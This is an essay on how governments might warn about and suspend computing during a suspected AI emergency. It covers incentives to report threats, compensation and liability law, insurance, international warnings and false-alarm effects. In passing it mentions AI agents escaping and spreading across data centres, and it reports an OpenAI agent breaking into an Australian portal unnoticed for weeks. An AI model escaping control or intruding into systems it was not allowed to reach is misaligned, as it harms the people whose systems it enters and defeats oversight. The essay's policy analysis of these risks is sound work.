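| 500 AI researchers | Unlikely but severe AI risk, or likely but moderate one | Worry about criticism: 3.56 for the unlikely risk, 2.96 for the likely one |

Caviola and colleagues repeated the storm study with 381 people in China. The Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they considered.

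The fear of blame seems justified. In another study, participants, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justifiable when the danger didn't materialise, even though the warner could not have known it wouldn't. People were more willing to warn if others already had or if there was objective evidence. Warners who had stated how unlikely the danger was lost less trust afterwards, so an engineer would do better to report "a 5% chance of an escape" than "an escape".

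The pattern is consistent across very different groups, but the differences are modest and the situations were imaginary. A real engineer might be more reluctant because their job is at risk, or less reluctant because real lives are. The studies can't show how many warnings never reach officials.

Even moderate reluctance to warn could affect a decision to suspend computing, because officials need to hear about threats that are probably not real. Suppose a source warns in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones, and fear of blame lowers those rates to 30% and 2%. Each warning then multiplies the odds that the threat is real by 15 instead of four. But officials hear about only 30 of every 100 real threats instead of 80, and they may hear about those later, after the engineer has spent days looking for proof.

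The person giving a warning and the people hearing it may also have different thresholds for acting. The discussion around an essay, *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, gives the example of a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a warning, while for his neighbours it is only ten times as bad. At a 5% chance of a wolf, he should call them and they should stay at home. Similarly, a safety researcher can be right to report a threat that officials are right not to act on, and nobody should punish the researcher for reporting it.

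Caviola and colleagues recommend systems for anonymous expert warnings. Such a system could publish an expert's reasons, evidence and qualifications but withhold the expert's name. Somebody would have to verify the qualifications privately, or a competitor could send in false alarms at no risk. Another option is to ask every monitoring team for a probability each week. Giving a number would then be part of the job, so nobody would have to volunteer to be the first to express worry.

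Regular estimates would also give officials a record to judge people by. If a team puts the chance of a real threat at 5% a hundred times, and the threat is real about five times, its estimates are good, even though about 95 of its warnings came to nothing. The essay on crying wolf argues for scoring predictions like this instead of denouncing every warning that doesn't come true. AI catastrophes are too rare to score, but a team could build a record on smaller questions, such as whether a flagged test run reached the open internet.

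### Countries that report outbreaks

Governments similarly fear the consequences of telling other countries about a disease. In November 2021, South African scientists reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant had already reached Europe. South Africa complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants.

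Keeping quiet can be much worse for everyone else. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) begins with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. Health authorities in the Chinese province of Guangdong reported unusual pneumonia cases to Beijing in November 2002, but China did not inform the World Health Organization until February 2003. Late that month, an infected doctor spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people. By May there were 7,000 cases in 30 countries.

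Malani and Laxminarayan model a government's decision whether to report a disease outbreak as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and others react to what that player reveals. The government has imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports one, it may receive medical help, but its trading partners may impose what Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) call "reporting sanctions", bans on trade and travel meant to stop the disease at the border. If it says nothing, it may avoid the bans but risks a larger epidemic.

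A simplified version shows how the incentives work. Let *q* be the probability that the outbreak is real, *B* the harm that foreign help would prevent, *S* the cost of sanctions after a report, and *U* the cost of any restrictions that suspicious neighbours impose on a country that stays silent. The government gains by reporting when

*qB* > *S* − *U*.

With invented figures of $1 billion for *B*, $300 million for *S* and nothing for *U*, a country should report if the outbreak is more than 30% likely to be real. If restrictions already cost it $200 million when it stays silent, the threshold falls to 10%. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*, the published version of the model, finds that not all sanctions discourage reporting. Sanctions based on fear of an undetected outbreak can encourage it, because they also hurt countries that stay silent.

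Better tests don't necessarily lead to more reports, either. If a more reliable test makes foreign governments take a report more seriously, they may respond with harsher sanctions. Doubling *S* to $600 million, with no penalty for silence, would raise the threshold to 60%. A country may also prefer not to look for outbreaks. One Health Trust (2011), summarising this research, notes that countries face no penalty for failing to report, and that tying financial help to reporting can give them another reason to cut back their own surveillance.

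The reporting of meningitis in Africa offers some evidence that these incentives matter. In 1988, Saudi Arabia introduced vaccination requirements for pilgrims, which placed a burden on countries known to have cases. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, found that fewer countries reported meningitis afterwards, especially among those that had reported relatively few cases before. From 1996, countries could get vaccine through an international arrangement, and more of those that had previously reported nothing began to report. But Africa also had an exceptionally large meningitis epidemic that year, so access to vaccine may not explain the whole increase.

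A country that finds a rogue AI system in its data centres could expect similar treatment. Other countries might block its network traffic, and customers might move their computing elsewhere. Its government would be more willing to warn others if they had already promised engineers and spare computing, and had agreed to block only the affected sites. Unlike with a virus, the AI system's home country may also regard the details as military or commercial secrets and be reluctant to share them.

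### Evidence, cost and an agreed channel

A warning is most useful if the people who receive it can check it themselves. Suppose a foreign government that officials barely trust says an AI agent is spreading, and this raises their probability that the threat is real only from 1% to 1.5%. The government also lists network addresses it says the agent is using. The officials' own engineers look for traffic to those addresses, which they would find in 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. If they find it, the probability rises to about 21%. The check matters far more than the sender's reputation, unless the sender could have planted the traffic.

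A sender can also show that it believes its own warning by accepting a loss. If a government asks others to suspend computing while its own data centres keep running, they will suspect that it wants an economic advantage. Its warning is more credible if it shuts those data centres down first. But requiring too large a loss would discourage honest warnings, as fear of blame does. Penalties should therefore apply to people who invent evidence, but not to those who report real evidence that turns out to have a harmless explanation.

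Governments can settle some of these questions before an emergency by agreeing on a communication channel. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would establish one for AI incidents. China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are similar, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

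The direct US-China alert channel for serious incidents still seemed to be under negotiation in late November. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described it as one aim of the coming talks in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Bessent's statement that they had agreed AI should never take major military actions autonomously. The next round of AI talks was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

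Many details were still missing. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will sit at each end. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides also need to agree on how quickly to report, what to share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply.

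Each government would have to learn of an incident before it could tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says both countries need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. He says they then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably need dedicated technical staff. Without reporting rules, a hotline would have done little in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian portal and the company took weeks to notice.

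Either government might also stop talking just when both need the channel. China called off meetings with the United States about avoiding military accidents at sea in August 2022, after the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An emergency line is easier to keep open than a series of meetings, but somebody still has to answer it and believe the caller. Using the channel for small incidents would help, because each side could learn how often the other's warnings are correct before having to decide whether to switch off its own data centres in response to one.

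## Who pays for the losses and who is liable

Shifting the cost of a suspension from one group to another changes how people behave beforehand, though it doesn't reduce the cost. Companies decide whether to keep backups or report trouble partly based on what they stand to lose, and a government that doesn't pay for a suspension may order one too easily. Under current American and British law, the businesses and patients who suffered losses would probably bear most of them.

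### How compensation changes behaviour

In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro examined what happens when a government may take people's land, for example to build a dam. Owners who know they will receive the full value of their buildings will build too much on land that may soon be flooded. They lose nothing if the government takes the land, so they can ignore that risk.

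Customers of a cloud region could neglect their backups for the same reason. Suppose a firm would lose $100 million in a suspension, but could reduce the loss to $20 million by spending $1 million a year on a backup system. If the chance of a suspension is 2% a year, the backup saves an average of $1.6 million a year and is worth buying. If the firm were fully compensated for its losses, it would gain nothing from the backup. Compensation for more than 37.5% of the loss would be enough to discourage the firm from buying it, because the firm would then keep less than $1 million of the average yearly saving.

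A fixed payment avoids this. If the government paid the firm $20 million whether or not it had a backup, the firm would still keep everything it saved by preparing. Someone would have to estimate in advance what a well-prepared hospital, bank or shop would lose, which is difficult but no harder than many insurance calculations.

Blume and his colleagues found that paying no compensation can work well if the government weighs everyone's losses, but not if it ignores costs outside its own budget. In the running example, officials who counted only $3 billion of the $30 billion cost would suspend computing at a probability of 0.2% instead of 2%. Making the treasury pay the whole $30 billion could make officials too reluctant to act. If they counted only the tenth of the prevented harm that would have fallen on public funds, they would wait until the probability reached 20%.

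### Paying farmers who report disease

Governments have a similar problem when they kill livestock to stop an epidemic. In 2009 the agricultural economists Benjamin Gramig, Richard Horan and Christopher Wolf pointed out that farmers know how carefully they have kept disease out and whether their animals are already infected, but the government doesn't. Governments attach conditions to compensation because a generous payment may make farmers careless, while a low one may lead them to hide an infection.

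Britain's bird flu scheme pays for healthy birds that officials kill, but not for birds already sick. If a flock has 100,000 birds worth £5 each, a farmer who calls the authorities when 1,000 are sick receives £495,000, while one who waits until 40,000 are sick receives £300,000. The American scheme also requires larger poultry farms to have a plan for keeping disease out before they can claim.

A government could pay data-centre owners in the same way, according to how many machines investigators find clean. An owner who noticed an intruder would then lose money by waiting to report it. But investigators may be unable to tell whether a hidden AI agent has gone from a server, whereas a vet can test a chicken for flu.

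The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on penalties instead. It would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general requirements, which would include a duty to report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident leads to a shutdown that costs the developer $50 million, while keeping quiet carries a one in five chance that officials find out 30 days after the deadline. If they do, the developer loses the $50 million and pays a $60 million fine. Keeping quiet then costs $22 million on average, less than half as much as reporting.

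If the government paid $30 million to developers who reported on time and nothing to the rest, reporting would cost only $20 million and become the better choice. The bill's incentives to report are weaker. Officials setting a fine would have to consider whether the company had disclosed its violation voluntarily, and the public could not use freedom-of-information laws to obtain the non-public information the company submitted.

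Compensating a developer whose system caused the emergency would also weaken its incentive to prevent one. The money would probably do more good if it went to data-centre owners, who are often well placed to notice trouble and usually did not build the system. A developer that hid an escape could face a much larger fine.

### Emergencies in American law

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but several Supreme Court decisions suggest that this requirement would rarely help the victims of a suspension.

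In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army destroyed oil terminals belonging to Caltex and other companies. The government later paid for fuel and transport equipment, but not for the terminals. In 1952 the US Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing more, because the army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy. The majority compared this to an old rule that people may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Justice William O. Douglas disagreed, arguing that the public should pay when an owner loses property for the common good.

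In 1969, the court also rejected a claim from the YMCA. Rioters in the Panama Canal Zone had badly damaged one of its buildings while American soldiers were sheltering inside, and the YMCA argued that the army's use of the building entitled it to compensation. The court disagreed, largely because the soldiers had been there to defend the building. A government could make the same argument to a hospital whose servers it had switched off to protect them from an AI agent.

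A wartime order to gold mines is closer to a compute suspension. In 1942 the government ordered most American gold mines to stop work, hoping that the miners would move to more useful jobs. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. But in 1951 the Court had required compensation for a coal company whose mine the government took over to prevent a strike. An owner whose machines officials order off therefore has a weaker claim to compensation than one whose machines they take over.

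Customers would find it even harder to claim compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire steel plate output, and a buyer called Omnia lost a valuable contract. The court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A firm that rents computing in a suspended data centre would have much the same problem.

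Courts also rejected most claims from businesses that states closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, held in 2020 that the closures there were not takings, partly because they were temporary. But in 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords pursue a claim over a federal ban on evictions, because the ban had forced them to keep tenants on their property. That reasoning might help a data-centre owner if officials ordered the owner to keep a suspect system running so that they could watch it.

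### When there was no emergency

All these cases involved a real war, riot or disease. If a government suspended computing because of an AI threat that never existed, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable belief in the danger was enough.

The most helpful recent case for owners began with wildfires in northern California in 2008. The US Forest Service fought them by lighting other fires, which burned more than 1,700 acres of timberland owned by a company, TrinCo. The government argued that necessity excused it from paying. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that this defence requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was really necessary, and sent the case back for the government to prove all three. Taken literally, the ruling means that a false alarm would defeat the defence, however sensible the order had seemed. But the wildfires were real, so the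 court didn't have to consider an honest mistake about whether there was any danger.

Older court decisions differ on whether officials are personally liable for such mistakes. In 1891 the highest court in Massachusetts held local officials personally liable for killing a healthy horse that they mistakenly thought had glanders, a contagious disease. In 1851, however, the US Supreme Court said that an army officer who seized property on reasonable but false information would not be personally liable, although the government would still have to pay the owner. The Supreme Court's approach seems fairer for a suspension, since few officials would order one if they might have to pay for the losses themselves.

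In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. Two justices noted that the court had never decided when, if ever, necessity excuses the government from paying.

Even if the government lost this defence, owners would still have to show that a suspension was a taking, and the gold-mine and Covid decisions make that hard. They would have the best chance if officials took over or destroyed their machines, or kept them off for months. A hospital that lost access to its records for three days would probably get no compensation, whether or not the threat was real.

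The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to change this. Users would get a warning where possible, but the bill as introduced has no clause requiring anyone to compensate them for their losses.

### The British amendment

In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the opposite view from *Caltex* on very similar facts. It held that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the right to compensation retrospectively. If a court awarded compensation for a suspension costing tens of billions, a government might be tempted to cancel it by legislation too.

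The shutdown clause that the House of Commons considered in June 2026, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), mentions compensation. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked on the clause with a campaign group, then proposed it with the support of eleven other MPs.

The clause would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves two powers. The first was to order a shutdown if a minister had reasonable grounds to believe there was an AI emergency. The second was to enforce rules for data centres, such as installing shutdown equipment, holding exercises and completing checks before restarting. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was breaking those rules or about to, they could close its premises or turn off its systems themselves.

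An operator could seek compensation only if officials had used the enforcement power. They would then have to tell the operator that it could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements or order compensation. An operator whose doors officials had forced might therefore be paid, while one that obeyed a shutdown order at once would have no right to compensation under the clause. The livestock schemes do the opposite and reward farmers for cooperating. This difference was probably an oversight, and the regulations could have corrected it.

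The clause also gives no rule for deciding who deserves compensation or how much. Judges could award compensation to an operator for a reasonable mistake by the government, but they wouldn't have to. Customers could not apply at all. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown. However, the text requires only notice of action already taken.

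The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause, and Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a new version there. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale, and adds prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the rules.

Adding a paragraph on prison sentences changed the numbering, but nobody updated the cross-references. Read literally, the text requires officials to mention the High Court only after they use "powers" in a paragraph that now lists criminal penalties. A judge would probably see what Clement-Jones and Kidron meant, but an operator with a large claim would prefer not to depend on that.

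The government rejected the idea in September, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed its own milder amendment, meant to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

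The government also proposed wider powers to protect national security in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Its amendments would let a minister order a provider of essential services to stop using or disable a particular supplier's products. A minister could make hospitals switch off a suspect AI model, for example. The clauses creating the power do not mention compensation. They would also let the minister forbid an organisation to reveal that it has received an order, so a business that lost a service might never learn that the government was responsible.

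### The wrong cucumbers

A false accusation can be very costly even if nobody orders a shutdown. In May 2011 a strain of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, was making people in northern Germany seriously ill, and many of them had eaten raw vegetables. On 26 May Hamburg's health authority announced that it had found harmful *E. coli* on Spanish cucumbers and identified them as a source of the outbreak.

Five days later, further tests showed that the bacteria on the cucumbers were not the strain that was making people ill. In June investigators traced the outbreak, which killed more than 50 people, to sprouts from a farm in northern Germany, probably grown from Egyptian seeds. By then shoppers across Europe had stopped buying Spanish vegetables, and Russia had banned fresh vegetables from the whole European Union. Spanish growers estimated their losses at about €200 million a week.

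The EU first offered growers €150 million, then raised the offer to €210 million, and eventually paid about €227 million across Europe. Roughly €71 million of that went to Spain, enough to cover about two and a half days' losses by the growers' own estimate. The scheme generally paid no more than half the usual price for cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces, peppers and courgettes that growers had withdrawn from sale or left unharvested between 26 May and the end of June.

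The payments were low, but they came quickly because the EU already had a farm budget and officials who knew how to pay growers. No government has an equivalent arrangement for people who lose access to computing. Those people would probably have to wait for a new law, and many small firms could close before it passed.

One Spanish company, Frunet, sued the city of Hamburg for about €2.3 million. In 2015 a Hamburg court held the city liable because it had publicly linked the company to the outbreak without sufficient evidence. The EU money addressed a different problem, the losses growers suffered from the warning about raw vegetables. That warning could be reasonable while people were dying, and growers could still deserve help. Naming Frunet before the tests were finished added little protection for the public.

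Officials could make a similar distinction when they suspect an AI system. They may have to tell a cloud provider immediately which accounts to stop, but they can usually wait for better evidence before publicly naming the account holders.

### One hospital's lost day

Most people who lose money in a suspension would first try to recover it under their contracts. Suppose a hospital group pays a cloud provider $300,000 a month, and a one-day suspension costs the group $2 million in cancelled appointments and overtime.

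Cloud providers usually promise that a service will be available for a certain share of each month, and give customers a credit on their bill if it isn't. A day's outage reduces availability in a 30-day month to 96.7%. If the contract gives a 30% credit for availability between 95% and 99%, a hospital that pays $300,000 a month and loses $2 million in the outage gets a $90,000 credit, which covers 4.5% of its loss.

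A hospital that lost its computing service because of a government order probably couldn't recover its losses from the provider. Contracts commonly excuse a company from obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control, which lawyers call force majeure. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long included government orders among these events. If the provider rents its buildings, its landlord may have a similar clause, so the landlord could refuse to compensate the provider and the provider could refuse to compensate the hospital.

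These clauses also give companies a reason to wait for an order. If a provider shuts down a whole region on its own initiative, innocent customers may sue, and it can't blame the government. If it waits for an official order, it has a much better defence, but the AI system has more time to spread. A law could remove this problem by protecting companies that stop machines in good faith and report it immediately.

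The developer of the suspect system might be unable to claim force majeure, because courts are reluctant to excuse a company for an event that its own carelessness caused. But its contracts may still limit how much it has to pay. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in 2024 over a faulty update that grounded its flights and, Delta said, cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited any damages to a few million dollars. In 2025, a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence, to which such limits often don't apply.

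The hospital could turn to its insurers instead. Ordinary business policies cover lost income only when there is physical loss or damage to property, and a server that officials have switched off is undamaged. American courts rejected most Covid claims for this reason, although North Carolina's Supreme Court sided with a group of restaurants in 2024. Many businesses in Britain had policies that covered disease or official restrictions without requiring damage, and the UK Supreme Court ruled largely in their favour in 2021.

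Cyber insurance often covers failures at a supplier, but only after a waiting period. If the hospital's policy has a 12-hour wait and its losses are spread evenly over the day, it can claim at most about $1 million. Many cyber policies also exclude losses caused by government orders. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required certain cyber policies to exclude some attacks backed by foreign states, so the hospital may not know whether it is covered until investigators find out who was responsible.

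Some firms buy policies that pay a fixed sum once a service has been down for an agreed time. These policies pay out faster and lead to fewer arguments about damage, but an insurer might not be able to pay thousands of customers for the same suspension. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses. Insurers might want a similar promise before covering a mass suspension.

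### Stopping wrongly and failing to stop

People who can't recover their losses from a contract or an insurer may try to sue whoever made the decision. In the United States, they would have little chance against the federal government, which can't be sued for negligence over decisions that involve policy judgement, even if officials abused their discretion. Deciding whether to suspend computing is clearly such a decision. A claim might succeed over a careless mistake in carrying it out, such as an engineer cutting the power to the wrong building.

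Companies that obey a shutdown order also need protection from liability. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law that lets the government direct industry in an emergency, protects companies from liability for damages that result from following orders under it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause. A company that shut down its model as ordered would have to rely on its contracts for protection, and people who had no contract with it, such as patients of a hospital that used the model, could still sue.

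Immunity protects the company but leaves the victim with nobody to sue. Congress avoided this problem in the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries instead. About 4,000 people filed claims. A law on suspensions could likewise protect companies that obeyed and let patients harmed by the shutdown claim from the government.

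Officials who fail to order a suspension run even less legal risk in the United States, where the Constitution generally doesn't require the government to protect people from harm by others. But elsewhere, a reassuring statement can lead to prosecution. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Prosecutors said the seven had wrongly reassured residents six days before the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld the official's conviction, with a shorter sentence. Experts who know of the case might reasonably refuse to tell the public that an AI system is under control.

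Liability rules push California's electricity companies towards cutting power too readily. The companies can be liable for fires that their power lines start even if they weren't negligent, and in 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) agreed to pay fire victims $13.5 billion. But when PG&E cut off customers to prevent fires that autumn, it didn't have to compensate them. Anthony Gantner, a customer, sought $2.5 billion for those who had lost power, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that his lawsuit could not go ahead because it would interfere with the state regulator's supervision of the power cuts.

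The cost-loss rule shows why this matters. If a company pays a share *a* of the cost of stopping and a share *b* of the harm that stopping would prevent, its own threshold for stopping is

*p* > (*a*/*b*) × *C*/(*eL*).

A company that pays for fires but not for power cuts has an *a* of zero, so it gains by cutting the power at the slightest risk, unless its regulator or angry customers restrain it. A cloud provider that had to compensate customers for a needless shutdown, but not the victims of an escaped AI, would almost never shut down. If a company paid a tenth of both losses, its threshold would be 2% in the running example, the same as society's. So a law could give companies the right incentive without making them pay for everything, as long as they paid the same share of both losses.

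### Charging whoever caused the alarm

Gantner claimed that PG&E's neglected equipment had made the power cuts necessary, not that the company had been wrong to cut the power in dangerous weather. Someone harmed by a suspension could similarly blame an AI developer that had let a system escape, or had kept such poor records that officials couldn't rule out an escape.

American courts are often unwilling to make companies pay for purely financial losses. A 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the gas company didn't owe the businesses anything for those losses, partly because the court saw no clear limit to such claims once it allowed them. Losses from a mass suspension of computing would spread much further.

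Governments have trouble recovering their own costs too. After railway tank cars carrying liquefied gas derailed in Flagstaff, Arizona, the city tried to charge the railway for evacuating residents. A federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that taxpayers normally bear the cost of emergency services unless lawmakers decide otherwise.

Lawmakers have decided otherwise for some dangers. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes those responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up and for some lost profits, including those of businesses whose own property is undamaged. American nuclear law is an even better model, because it can cover an emergency in which no radioactive material escapes. Nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Since 1988 this system has also covered the cost of a precautionary evacuation, if the danger was imminent and a state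 or local official reasonably decided that people had to leave.

A similar fund for AI could pay hospitals and small firms quickly after a suspension, without waiting for a court to decide whose system was responsible. Large developers could pay into it according to how much computing they used, and those with poor security could pay more. Careful companies would still pay something for the mistakes of careless ones. The fund also couldn't collect from some developers, such as a foreign company or an anonymous group running a model that anyone could download.

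Developers shouldn't have to pay for every false alarm, though. If a government's faulty detector caused the suspension, charging the developer would punish the wrong party and give the government no reason to fix the detector. Charging a developer whenever its own report led to a needless suspension would be worse, because developers would stop reporting. It would be sensible to charge those who hid evidence, falsified records or ignored basic security, and use the fund to pay for honest mistakes.

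Investigators would need good records to apply such a rule, and the record-keeping duty in the AI Kill Switch Act would help. But the secrecy that encourages companies to report could also make it hard for victims to find out what had happened, unless a court ordered the company to disclose it.

### Acting on another country's warning

Suppose the United States warns Ireland that a dangerous AI system is running in Irish data centres. Ireland suspends them, and the warning turns out to be wrong. Irish businesses would generally be unable to sue the American government in Irish courts, which give foreign governments immunity for official acts of this kind. American courts would treat the warning as a policy decision. International law makes a country responsible for breaking its obligations, but an honestly mistaken warning probably doesn't break any. The losses would therefore stay in Ireland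 unless the two governments had agreed otherwise.

Countries have occasionally paid for an emergency they caused abroad. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for finding and removing the radioactive debris, relying partly on a 1972 treaty on damage from space objects, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, no treaty required the Soviet Union to compensate its neighbours, and West Germany itself compensated farmers who could not sell their vegetables. An AI emergency would be more like Chernobyl, because there is no treaty on who should pay.

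This could lead a country to ignore a warning that deserves action. For example, a suspension might cost the country with the data centres $4 billion and, if the threat is real, prevent $100 billion of harm there and $400 billion elsewhere. If the probability of the threat is 2%, suspending would prevent an average of $2 billion of harm in the host country, which is less than the cost, and $8 billion elsewhere. All the countries would be better off on average if the others paid the host between $2 billion and $8 billion to suspend.

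Countries would have no time to negotiate such a payment during the emergency, so they could agree in advance that those asking for a suspension would cover a fixed share of its cost, whether or not the threat proved real. This would also make warnings more believable, but the share would have to be small enough that governments would still give one when they thought the threat was only 5% likely to be real. Poor countries might need help from a common fund.

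### Who would bear the loss

| Rule | Data-centre owners | Their customers | Developer of the suspect system | Taxpayers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present American law, with the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced | Bear their own losses, unless officials take over or destroy the machines | Bear nearly all their own losses, less any insurance | Loses sales; may owe damages if negligent | Pay little beyond the emergency response | Officials may suspend too easily, and companies may hide incidents |
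| NC12, had it become law | May get compensation after enforcement action; no express right if they obey | Bear their own losses | Same as owners if officials use enforcement powers against it | Pay whatever the High Court orders | Companies that cooperate may get less than those that don't |
| Full compensation from the government | Lose nothing | Lose nothing | Loses nothing, if the scheme includes it | Pay for everything | Nobody pays for backups, and the treasury resists justified suspensions |
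| Fixed payments for those who report promptly | Bear anything above the payment, or everything if they report late | Bear anything above the payment, if the scheme includes them | Excluded, or paid only for early reporting | Pay the fixed sums | Investigators may be unable to tell which machines are clean |
| Developer pays for every alarm | Recover their losses if the developer can pay | Recover their losses if the developer can pay | Pays for everything until it goes bankrupt | Pay what the developer can't | Developers stop reporting |
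| Industry fund, as for nuclear power | Recover most losses, up to the fund's limit | Recover most losses, up to the fund's limit | Contributes to the fund; pays more if it hid evidence or was careless | Pay only if the government agrees to cover losses above the limit | Careful developers pay for careless ones |
| Acting on a foreign warning with no agreement | Depends on their own country's rules | Depends on their own country's rules | Probably hard to sue if it is abroad | Those in the country that acts pay for any compensation | Countries ignore warnings that would mainly protect others |

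## What repeated false alarms do to compliance

In the running example, a suspension always prevents half of the threatened loss, which assumes that data-centre operators obey the fifth order as readily as the first. But about eleven alarms in twelve would be false, so a government that followed the cost-loss rule would soon order several suspensions over false alarms, and operators might become less willing to comply.

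After a false alarm, people may believe the next warning less, or they may believe it but refuse to accept the losses from complying again. The officials who issued the false alarm may also demand stronger evidence before they issue another warning. Better evidence may restore belief, and compensation may make the losses bearable, but neither helps if officials no longer give the order.

### Experiments with shocks and icy roads

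The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, calling it off and then threatening them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. In a related experiment, described in *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they couldn't avoid. Half of them also had to do another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. The heart rates of that half then showed less fear. Relief at the end of one threat may therefore dull people's response to another, but heart rate is weak evidence of whether they would obey an order.

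In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave participants an overnight temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, then asked them to choose between salting a town's roads and risking a large penalty if the roads froze. Those who had experienced more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate among the 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, and a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and the quality of decisions.

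In one version of this task, salting a road cost $1,000 and an icy road cost $6,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the probability of freezing was above about 17%. Advice based on that rule was the best possible, but it usually turned out to be unnecessary, and participants generally ignored it. A government that suspended computing at a 2% probability of a real threat would look wrong far more often.

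The wording of a warning also matters. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a game in which players decided whether to pay to avoid a possible loss. A recommendation alone worked better than a probability alone when the best choice was to carry on as usual. The probability worked better when the best choice was to take precautions, because the recommendation's false certainty made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. A forecast that gave both had most of the advantages of each.

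These experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms because the researchers control how many each player sees. But the players risk little, and complying with an alarm doesn't require them to do anything as disruptive as closing a business for a week.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can study the effect in real life. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). With other conditions held constant, raising the ratio by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%.

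If this estimate is right, repeated false alarms cause deaths. But the comparison is indirect, because casualty records don't identify who heard a warning and ignored it. Areas where forecasters struggle to identify tornadoes might also be more dangerous in ways the analysis didn't account for.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) both surveyed people about what they had done, but reached different answers.

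| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
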